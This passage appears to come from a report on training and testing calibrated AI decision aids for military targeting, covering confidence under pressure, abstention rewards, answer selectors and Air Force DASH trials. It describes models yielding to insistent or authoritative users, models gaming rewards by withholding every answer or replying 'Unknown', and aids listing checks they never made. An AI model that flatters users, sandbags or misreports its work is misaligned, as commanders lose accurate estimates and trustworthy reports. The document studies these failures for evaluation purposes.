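A model often can't finish reasoning in time. *Late but Valuable* (2026) set a deadline of 2.1 seconds, and the answers that gained most from reasoning all missed it, as did all 454 answers with more than 150 tokens of reasoning. A ship's crew with 50 seconds has time for more reasoning, but developers should still measure calibration at the deadline the crew will face, because results from tests without a time limit don't apply to interrupted answers.

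### When the user insists

A commander who expects a launcher may answer the aid's "70 percent" with "That's wrong, look again." *AssertBench* (2025) found that models' calibration error was highest when users disagreed with them and lowest when users agreed. The difference between the best and worst conditions was nearly 68 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 15 for Anthropic's models, so the problem depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

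Claims of authority add to the pressure. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave up right answers to agree with a wrong majority, and the rate stayed high when the majority had credentials, whatever standing the researchers assigned to the model. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that authority labels can sway open models towards an answer whether or not it is right. Repetition may have a similar effect. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) cites experiments in which repeating a claim outweighed the credibility of its source.

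None of these experiments used military rank. A team could adapt *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), in which a superior, a colleague or a client's finance chief challenges an AI auditor's estimate. Other copies of the auditor receive a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate, which separates the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again. The challenges in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) range in claimed expertise from "I work in this field" to a board-certified specialist, and a military version could range in rank from lieutenant to general.

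An aid should listen to the commander, who may know something it doesn't. It should raise its 70 percent confidence if the officer types "a patrol saw it fire an hour ago", but not if the officer only repeats that the vehicle is a launcher. In the earlier example, a rise from 70 to 85 percent would pass the 80 percent limit for firing. The aid should therefore record what changed the number, so that anyone reviewing the strike can see whether it was a patrol report or the officer repeating the claim.

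### When conditions differ from training

Calibration also gets worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of 17.6 percentage points on questions like those in training and 30.5 on others. Further training for calibration reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large.

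Rescaling confidence afterwards has the same weakness. Moon rescaled confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the rescaling to another set. At a limit of 75 percent, the result was worse than adding the "I abstain" line. Both sets contained short factual questions in English, so they differed much less than one country's vehicles and terrain differ from another's.

Rescaling the aid's confidence requires recent answers that someone has checked. On the first day of a war, there may be none from that front. The enemy also has a reason to change conditions, for example by using decoys that look like the launchers in the training images. Even if the aid analyzes each image as well as before, its probabilities will be wrong if launchers become much rarer or much more common. For the same reason, most Patriot alarms can be false when nearly all the aircraft overhead are friendly.

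These studies took their questions from trivia, school and competition mathematics, and academic science. None tested a targeting system, real intelligence reports or military imagery. The confidence score for a yellow box in drone video also comes from a computer-vision model, which needs its own measurements. An army therefore can't assume that GPT-4o's 77 percent, or any other figure here, would hold for a vehicle in a walled yard.

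### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests provide more relevant evidence for intelligence questions about the future, such as whether a brigade will cross a border this month. Contestants give probabilities for real events before the outcomes are known, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The organisers later score the forecasts, rewarding both calibration and giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

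The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
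|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 57 percent chance to an outcome that the professionals gave 70 percent, and −0.26 if they gave it 69.8 percent. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

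The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them, so its comparison is less direct than Metaculus's.

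In the spring season, Metaculus also gave bots less time than professionals, 90 minutes for each question instead of three days. Ninety minutes is still much longer than an officer with a two-minute deadline has, and extra reasoning raised the scores of all eight models that Metaculus ran in both a standard version and one that reasoned more.

These results show that AI systems can produce very good probabilities on open-ended questions about war and politics, which the trivia tests couldn't show. They apply to complete systems that search the news and combine several forecasts. A single reply from a chatbot may be much worse. Wilson found that combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, so adding more models doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

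Commanders also tend to ask conditional questions, such as what the enemy will do if they strike a certain battery, while most contest questions ask only whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions as an area where researchers still need to learn how far the bots' skill extends. Intelligence staff also work with secret sources and an enemy who plants false evidence, and they may never learn the true outcomes, without which nobody can tell whether the aid's 70 percent estimates were right.

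### A correct reading of an outdated file

Even an aid with excellent calibration in every test can be confidently wrong about one building, because its probability depends on the information it receives. Suppose a database lists 1,000 sites as military and ten of them no longer are. An aid that reads only the database gives every site a 99 percent probability of being military. Its calibration error is zero because 990 of the sites are military, but it gives the same 99 percent to the ten that are not.

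Now suppose that nobody has reviewed 50 of the entries for more than five years. Ten of these are out of date, and eight of those ten sites have become schools, clinics or homes. The chance that a site with an old entry is still military is

P(military) = P(entry current) × P(military if current) + P(entry outdated) × P(military if outdated)

= 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

The aid displays 99 percent for these sites too, because nothing in its input distinguishes them from the other 950. If the limit for firing is 91 percent, as it is for a possible ambulance, a commander would strike at 99 percent but get a new photograph at 84 percent.

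No method of measuring a model's confidence can reveal this error. The token probabilities will be high because the entry is clear. Ten repeated answers will agree because they all come from the same entry, and the model will say its confidence is high for the same reason. More reasoning won't help unless it leads the system to look for another source. In Minab, a model that read only the official record would have been justified in giving "military" a high probability.

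The aid lacks an error rate for old entries, which the military can learn only by sending people to recheck a random sample. If the recheck showed that one old entry in six was wrong, the aid could use that rate and display about 84 percent. Until then, the aid should state the condition along with the number: "99% if the 2019 file is still correct. No newer image."

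## How to train a model to say what it has not verified

An aid can't detect an outdated file if nothing in its input reveals the problem. But developers can train it to lower its estimate when evidence is missing and to say which check hasn't been done. The usual way of training language models teaches them to give a confident estimate anyway and leave out the missing check.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

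After a language model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. "Cannot tell" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than withholding an answer.

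*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that deducts nothing for mistakes. The paper reviewed ten popular public tests that companies use to compare models and found similar scoring. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give it fewer marks than a flawed answer.

*TruthRL* (2025) shows the effect during training. When only right answers were rewarded, the model soon answered almost every question, but when a wrong answer scored −1 and declining to answer scored 0, it kept declining a meaningful share of questions.

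### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Kalai and colleagues propose writing a required confidence, t, into each question. A right answer earns 1, withholding earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). If q is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. For the vehicle in the walled yard, q is 0.7. At t = 0.9, the answer "launcher" would lose 2 points on average, so the model should withhold it.

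An earlier example had an aid with 80 answers on good evidence, 95 percent of them right, and 20 on thin evidence, 45 percent of them right. The penalty reverses its incentive to guess:

| Total score | Gives all 100 answers | Withholds the 20 on thin evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers earn 1, anything else 0 | 85 | 76 |
| Right answers earn 1, wrong ones cost 9 | −50 | 40 |

A developer who trains with a single threshold t builds one judgment about how harmful different mistakes are into the model. But a ship's crew may have to fire at a 10 percent chance of a missile, while an officer whose target could be an ambulance needs 91 percent confidence before firing. The aid therefore has to either follow the threshold the user sets or report its probability and let the commander apply the threshold.

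### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the first approach on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They drew t at random for each problem, wrote it into the prompt and applied the penalty above. The model withheld answers about equally often at every value of t. It withheld too many even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carried no penalty.

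*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a routine step in GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO scores several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

Suppose two of four attempts are right, and each right answer scores 1. If each wrong answer scores −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If each wrong answer scores −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, 1, −1 and −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty.

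He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties would then have dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the scores for high values of t. This scaling doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected score than withholding an answer. They trained a version of the same small model on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of answers withheld rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The target had little effect on models trained by earlier methods.

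Still, a commander who asked for 90 percent would have got 81. That is 19 wrong answers in every hundred instead of 10.

### When a model stops answering

A heavy penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to withhold every answer. Suppose an aid is right 70 percent of the time, and it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for withholding. Answering every question loses an average of 2 points per question, so withholding every answer scores better. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent, but training can make the model withhold those answers too.

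*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a model answers fewer questions during training. The model learns whether answering improves its score only from the questions it answers, so this signal fades as it answers fewer. A standard training safeguard that normally pulls the model back towards its original behaviour also fades. Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero, which looks like progress to the developers.

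In one of their experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model later began answering again, as their theory predicts, but they ran that test only once. They also found that once answers become rare, GRPO's division makes a penalty of any size act like a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer at 50 percent confidence even if the developer wanted 90.

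Developers can catch this collapse early by plotting coverage, the share of questions answered, alongside the score. Che and colleagues prefer to avoid it by having the model answer every question and state a probability. Ordinary software then decides which answers to withhold.

### Scoring the stated probability

The reward for this approach gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated probability p:

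Reward = o − (p − o)²

As before, o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For the vehicle in the yard, stating 70 percent earns 0.49 on average, 90 percent earns 0.45, and 100 percent earns 0.40.

Wu and colleagues derived this reward from the penalty scheme. We assume that the commander's threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the software displays an answer only if p is at least t. A displayed answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A withheld answer scores 2t − 1, which keeps the break-even point at t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns p from the thresholds at which it is displayed and p − p² from those at which it is withheld, for a total of 2p − p². A wrong answer earns −p and p − p², for a total of −p². These are the two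 values of the Brier reward, so training on it prepares a model for every threshold at once.

Their small model was trained on mathematics and then tested on factual questions. It got far fewer right than Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was similar to theirs.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the same reward on questions with missing evidence, which is closer to an intelligence officer's problem. Each question required facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of these and mixed in irrelevant paragraphs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 such questions.

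| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions like those in training | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on those questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, ordinary training made calibration worse, while the Brier reward roughly halved the original error. But an average gap of 21 points is still far too large for a decision to fire, because an aid that displayed 91 percent confidence might be right only 70 percent of the time.

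Damani and colleagues also tested their model without the analysis of its doubts that it normally writes before stating its confidence. The average response shrank from 249 to 113 tokens, and the calibration error on familiar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. That is still much lower than the 0.37 from ordinary training, so an aid with little time could skip the analysis.

### Rewards that make giving up pay

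Small changes to the reward can ruin it. If a developer drops the point for a right answer and uses only the Brier score, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

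Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the point for a right answer makes the average reward for honest answers q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below 50 percent. The model then does better by giving up on those questions. The table gives the model's accuracy on reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the sources.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
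| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With rewards like the last one, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. This hides information, even though it looks like proper withholding. A 40 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher would be a good reason to send a drone, but the officer would not learn of that chance.

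Tan and colleagues also designed rewards to make models overconfident or underconfident, and the trained models mostly leaned the intended way. A commander's threshold already accounts for the harm of a mistaken strike, such as civilian deaths after a false 95 percent. An army that chose an underconfident aid to reduce that harm would count it twice, and its crews would be less likely to fire at a real missile. The most underconfident reward also cut accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics dataset from 53 to 33 percent.

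### A separate answer selector

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate answer selector to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The software displays an answer only if its estimate passes a set threshold.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with training the model itself to withhold answers. They had Qwen3-14B give four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, then trained a selector on the 8,000 answers, each labelled right or wrong. Their baseline was the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, rescaled on 500 other questions. The table averages coverage over required confidence levels of 65 and 85 percent and pools the errors.

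| | Model's own estimate | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, TriviaQA | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Share of those answers that were wrong | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Questions answered, NQ-Open | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Share of those answers that were wrong | 63.6% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, the selector let through more answers and fewer of them were wrong. Training the model itself to withhold answers gave no consistent gain because results varied too much between runs. It also took about two hours per run, compared with 40 minutes for the selector.

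The selector's advantage only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. At a required confidence of 85 percent, at most 15 percent of the displayed answers should be wrong. On TriviaQA, 11.3 percent were wrong, but on NQ-Open 33.8 percent were, and withholding every answer would have scored better. The NQ-Open result was partly due to strict marking. A partial review found that the marking program had rejected many correct answers, but correcting those still left the selector's average score on NQ-Open slightly below zero.

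Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that trained withholding can look better than it is, because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. They therefore compared methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, using three models and three datasets. Of the questions that TruthRL's method withheld, the original model would have got 84.3 percent wrong, compared with 84.6 percent of those withheld by a good selector on the original model. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers, not from better choices about which to withhold.

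They therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and added a selector that reads the model's internal activity. The selector's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The stronger argument for a selector is that headquarters could change its threshold for bunkers or aircraft by editing one number. By contrast, when the team retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for withholding, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

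A selector that reads internal activity also adds very little work after the first answer, so it would suit a ship's crew better than one that compares repeated answers.

### Gains that don't carry over

Intelligence summaries depend more on documents than on what a model remembers. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to answer from five retrieved passages. The reward combined a Brier penalty with a bonus for withholding an answer when most of the model's other attempts at the question were wrong. Calibration error fell by 30.8 percent on average but remained between 0.13 and 0.35. A model trained on TriviaQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on one new dataset, but the reverse happened on another.

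All of these experiments that tested new material found smaller or uneven gains on it. Developers could measure the drop by training an aid on vehicles from several regions and testing it on a region left out of training. Rescaling the aid's probabilities after deployment would require locally checked answers. If the army needed 500, the number Terven and colleagues used, and each check took ten minutes, ten analysts could finish in a little over eight hours.

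### Training under a deadline

A decision aid also has to handle deadlines, impatient senior officers and evidence that arrives late. The training scheme below is a proposal for extending the methods above to those conditions.

Developers would start with past cases where the truth later became known, such as a yard that a ground team visited, and write many versions of each. Some versions would differ only in pressure, with the request coming from a sergeant, a colonel or a general, in neutral or urgent words, with one of four deadlines. Others would differ only in evidence, for example by removing the radar pass or replacing a fresh image with an old one. Combining every form of the request with four sets of evidence would give 96 versions of the yard case.

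A general's request doesn't make the vehicle any more likely to be a launcher, so the model should give the same probability whatever the requester's rank or wording. The Brier reward already encourages this because the truth is the same in every version, and developers could add a penalty for any difference in the probabilities. They should compare only versions with the same deadline, since a model with less time to reason may rightly be less certain. The versions with different evidence matter just as much, because a model trained only on changes in pressure could learn to ignore everything officers type, including a report that a patrol saw the vehicle fire.

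Developers could encourage an early provisional answer and later corrections by scoring whatever is on the screen at each moment until the deadline. A displayed probability would earn 1 minus its squared error, and a blank screen would earn 0. Suppose the deadline is 120 seconds away, the vehicle is really a crane, and a radar result arrives after 60 seconds.

| Displayed probability of a launcher | Average score |
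|---|---|
| 70% from 5 seconds, corrected to 10% at 60 seconds | 0.73 |
| Blank until 60 seconds, then 10% | 0.50 |
| 70% from 5 seconds, never corrected | 0.49 |

An honest probability scores at least 0.75 on average for as long as it is on the screen, so the aid never improves its score by leaving the screen blank. Starting too high doesn't improve its score either. If its first estimates usually fall later, they were too high, and lower ones would have scored better.

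If an officer orders a strike after 20 seconds, before the correction arrives, the score can't undo it. The display should therefore label the early number as provisional and show when the radar result is due.

Developers can compare the aid's list of completed checks with the software's log, which records the images and radar tracks the aid opened. They could deduct points for every check that the aid lists but didn't make. They shouldn't reward longer lists, or the aid may learn to open files only to list them. A simpler option would be to have ordinary software fill in the list from the log, so that the language model can't invent an entry. Either way, the log needs to record whether the aid compared an image with the target's file, because opening the image is little evidence that the aid checked it.

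### Caveats that fit every answer

A model rewarded for adding caveats will learn to attach them to everything. To identify which caveats matter, developers can remove several pieces of evidence from a training case, then put each one back and measure how much it changes the aid's estimate. For example, restoring a radar pass might lower the estimate from 70 to 10 percent, while restoring a weather report leaves it at 70.

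The aid could then earn, for example, 0.2 points for naming the most important missing check and lose 0.05 points for every caveat it displays. Naming a check would gain points on average only if that check had more than a 25 percent chance of being the most important one. A caveat like "Verify before use" would always lose points because it names no check.

This scheme depends on correct labels. If developers label a site "military" because the target database does, they will reward the aid for trusting outdated entries. The labels have to come from evidence that the aid didn't receive, such as a ground visit or a later image. People tend to recheck sites that somebody already doubts, so past cases with such evidence may be unusual. Developers should therefore include a random sample of sites too.

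### Fixed rules on the age of records

Some of this behaviour needs no training. Ordinary software can check the date on a record and block the target if the record is too old. The result doesn't depend on who asks or how urgent the request sounds, and an inspector can read the rule.

We can use the waiting rule to choose the age limit. Suppose 2 percent of the military sites on a list become civilian each year. After y years, the chance that a site is still military is 0.98^y. If hitting civilians counts as a harm of 1,000, a check is worthwhile once that chance falls below 1 − d/1,000, where d is the loss from waiting.

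| Loss from waiting | Check when the chance falls below | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 3 months |
| 30 | 97% | 18 months |
| 70 | 93% | 3 years 7 months |

A fixed building usually belongs in the first row. The 2 percent is an illustration, and the military would have to measure the real rate. That rate is probably higher in a growing town than in a desert, so one limit may not suit both.

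The record for the school in Minab would have exceeded all three limits if the rule had used the date of the seven-year-old image. But staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating its entry, and a rule that counted each review as a fresh check might have accepted the record. The rule should therefore use the date of the newest image that somebody has compared with the record, and saving the file again shouldn't change that date.

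Age limits don't catch a recent record that was wrong from the start, so the aid still needs a good estimate of its own. Blocking would also be dangerous in air defence, where a crew can't stop to repair its equipment. There the software could display "IFF last tested 6 hours ago" and leave the crew free to fire.

Even for buildings, a commander must be able to override the block and record the reason, as with a confidence threshold. The override screen should show how old the image is and how long it would take to get a new one.

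## How to test the behaviour before and after deployment

In training, a decision aid may say which checks it hasn't done, yet omit this when a general wants an answer in ten seconds. An army can test for this before deployment by giving the aid the same evidence under different kinds of pressure. After deployment, the army needs records of what people do with the aid's answers.

### One case in eighteen versions

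The tester starts with a case that resembles those used in training and has a known answer, but that the developers have never seen. The tester then varies the deadline, the tone of the request and the state of the key source. The deadline is ten seconds, two minutes or an hour. The request is either calm ("Is this a launcher?") or insistent ("I need a yes on this launcher right now"). The key source, here a photograph of the yard, is a day old, two years old or missing. Together these give 18 versions of each case, so 100 cases give 1,800 trials.

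| What the tester changes | Effect on the checks | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calm to insistent wording | None | None |
| Longer deadline | More can finish in time | Little, until a result arrives |
| Old or missing photograph | A new photograph joins the list | Moves towards the base rate for such yards |

Suppose a search of recent reports takes one minute, a radar pass ten minutes and a new satellite photograph forty. With ten seconds left, the aid can only give its numerical estimate and a brief statement of doubt. With two minutes, it should run the search, and with an hour, it has time for all three. If it has an hour and answers without running any of these checks, it fails the test even if its answer is right.

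Language models often give slightly different numbers for the same prompt, so the tester should run each version several times before attributing a change to the wording. If the gap between the insistent and the calm version varies by about 8 percentage points from case to case, the average over 100 cases is uncertain by about 0.8 points, and an average rise of 3 points is almost certainly real. Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the tester should also count how often insistence alone moved an answer across the limit for firing.

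### What to measure

The first measure is the error rate at each level of coverage. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and counts the mistakes in the top 20 percent, the top 40 percent and so on, which allows a fair comparison between aids that answer different shares of the questions. The second measure, cost-weighted loss, adds up the harm from mistakes and delays, using the values that headquarters has set for that type of target. The third, needless withholding, counts the questions the aid declined even though a panel of analysts had judged the evidence good enough. The fourth counts false claims, meaning checks the aid lists in its answer that don't appear in the software's log.

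The table gives invented results for three aids on 100 questions, 80 with good evidence and 20 with thin evidence. Each wrong answer adds 100 penalty points and each radar pass adds 20. When an aid withholds an answer, an officer with an hour settles the question with a radar pass, but an officer with ten seconds has to guess and is wrong half the time.

| | Always answers | Withholds on thin evidence | Withholds widely |
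|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 15 (15%) | 4 (5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Needlessly withheld | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| False claims of a check | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss, one hour | 15 | 8 | 13 |
| Average loss, ten seconds | 15 | 14 | 31 |

The most cautious aid has the lowest error rate, but when an hour is available, it loses more than the second aid because it requests 40 unnecessary radar passes. With ten seconds, it is by far the worst of the three, while the aid that always answers nearly ties for first. A supplier who reports only the error rate, or only results from tests without a deadline, could therefore sell a ship's crew the wrong aid.

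The loss figures don't include the harm from false claims. An officer who reads that the aid has already compared the radar track won't ask for a radar pass, so a false claim can prevent a real check. A rate of six false claims in a hundred would be a good reason to reject the aid.

### How many trials a rare error needs

An army might want to know that an aid wrongly labels fewer than one building in 1,000 as military. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through n trials without an error would be 0.999^n. That chance falls to 5 percent at

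n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If a system completes about 3,000 trials without an error, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. For any test without errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence. A tester who expects one error needs about 4,750 trials to show the same one-in-1,000 limit, and one who expects two needs about 6,300.

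The 1,800 trials above provide much less evidence here than 1,800 independent trials would, because all 18 versions of a case contain the same vehicle. An aid that mistakes a crane for a launcher in one version may do so in all 18. Even if the aid makes no errors in 100 separate cases, that shows only that its error rate is probably below 3 percent.

A random sample also contains few of the hardest cases. If one database entry in 100 is out of date, 3,000 random sites include about 30 such entries. If the aid makes no mistakes on those 30, testers can conclude that it gets fewer than about one in ten outdated entries wrong, which keeps errors from this cause below one in 1,000 sites overall. But in a fast-growing town where one entry in ten is out of date, the aid could still be wrong at up to about one site in 100. Testers should therefore collect outdated entries deliberately. If the aid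 makes no mistakes on 300 of them, the upper limit on its error rate for such entries drops to about one in 100.

Even a proven error rate of one in 1,000 would allow 13 mistakes in a campaign with 13,000 targets, like the one against Iran.

### Why the officer has to be in the test

In laboratory studies, people have followed bad advice and rejected good advice, so the aid's error rate alone is not enough to predict how often a strike will be wrong. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to judge the person and the machine as a single system.

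If the aid answers 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the officer answers 75 correctly, the pair could do better than either alone. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only about four questions, and an officer who always knew which answer to believe would get 96 right. But an officer who overruled the aid on 20 questions at random would change 17 right answers to wrong ones and correct only three. The pair would then get 71 right, fewer than the 75 the officer gets alone.

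A proper test needs results for officers alone, for the aid alone and for the two together on equally difficult cases. Half the officers should start with the aid and half without it, because people improve with practice. They should be as tired and hurried as they would be in service, and the testers should leave out some warnings to see whether the officers notice. Such a test can compare two displays, but it is a slow way to find rare errors, since a crew handling 60 cases a day would need 50 days to get through 3,000.

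### What the Air Force measured in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has published results from a similar test. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings military staff and software developers together for two weeks to build planning aids and try them in simulated combat.

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Handling battle problems, from strikes to refuelling | Choosing a weapon for an identified target | Drawing up full plans |
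| Speed with AI | Seven times faster | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people alone | Not reported | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality | Machine errors on par with human errors | Accuracy on par with people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, in the first experiment, the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. They produced three times as many valid solutions with the AI. But everyone used the AI second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

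The second experiment shows that AI tools can produce solutions faster than people can check them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were 70 percent valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours.

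Some of the bad plans looked reasonable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Robert Claude cites proposals to use infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. With a flag reading "weather not checked", the staff would have known where to look.

Accounts of the speed-up in DASH 2 also differ widely. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, while a general put it at about 400 times in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Taking ten seconds instead of 16 minutes would be 96 times faster. The figures may come from timing different things, so a test plan should define in advance when timing starts and stops.

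In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports for the Air Force that judges in DASH 3 rated 97 percent of the machine's plans as good, against 48 percent of the people's. This compares the best of several tools with people in general. Picking the best tool after the test favours the machines, because the winner may also have been lucky. The percentages are also hard to judge without the number of plans behind them. If the judges had scored 33 machine plans, 97 percent would mean one bad plan, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 84 to nearly 100 percent.

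Ohlund also cautioned, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, given them about 20 pages to read beforehand and put them under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and document into a form its software could use. There may be no time for that in a real crisis, so a fair test would give the aid documents in their usual state. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

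The Air Force gave separate scores for people and machines in DASH 3, but none for people working with the tools. One participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a good start. That suggests staff using the tools might do better than staff alone, but whether they would also beat the best tool is unknown.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a chain, with the first identifying possible actions, the second choosing weapons and the third completing the plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said his team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. Mistakes can multiply along such a chain, so measuring the error rate was even more important here than in the earlier experiments. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that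 early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment that compared runs with and without the companies' tools and changed the rules of engagement partway through. The Air Force published no accuracy figures for that experiment either. Ohlund says future experiments will include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be a good opportunity to measure the tools' doubt about their own plans, which none of the published results do. The organisers could ask each tool for the probability that its plan is valid, compare it with the judges' verdict, and give credit for "no valid option found" when that is true. They would also need a separate test of target identification, since even a perfect plan for striking the yard doesn't help if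 the vehicle there is actually a crane.

### Benchmarks for withholding and for military decisions

Existing benchmarks each cover part of the problem. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, uses 20 datasets to test whether models withhold answers when they should, including on questions with false premises, missing details or outdated information. They found that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at this on average. The models they tested are now old, so the finding doesn't reliably predict how a new aid will score, but it is a reason to run the test on any new aid.

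Among the military tests, ARMOR had no "not sure" option, while the test using army veterans' questions recorded when models admitted they lacked knowledge. A team could fairly easily adapt ARMOR to test whether a model withholds an answer when it lacks a necessary fact, by adding a "cannot tell" option and deleting such a fact from half the questions. A good model should choose "cannot tell" often for those questions and rarely for the rest.

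Neither test includes a deadline, an outdated photograph or an officer. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS argue that the Pentagon lacks a systematic framework for benchmarking AI. Defence benchmarks make up only about 2 percent of AI evaluation efforts, and most of those cover narrow subjects such as cybersecurity.

### Who has to run the tests

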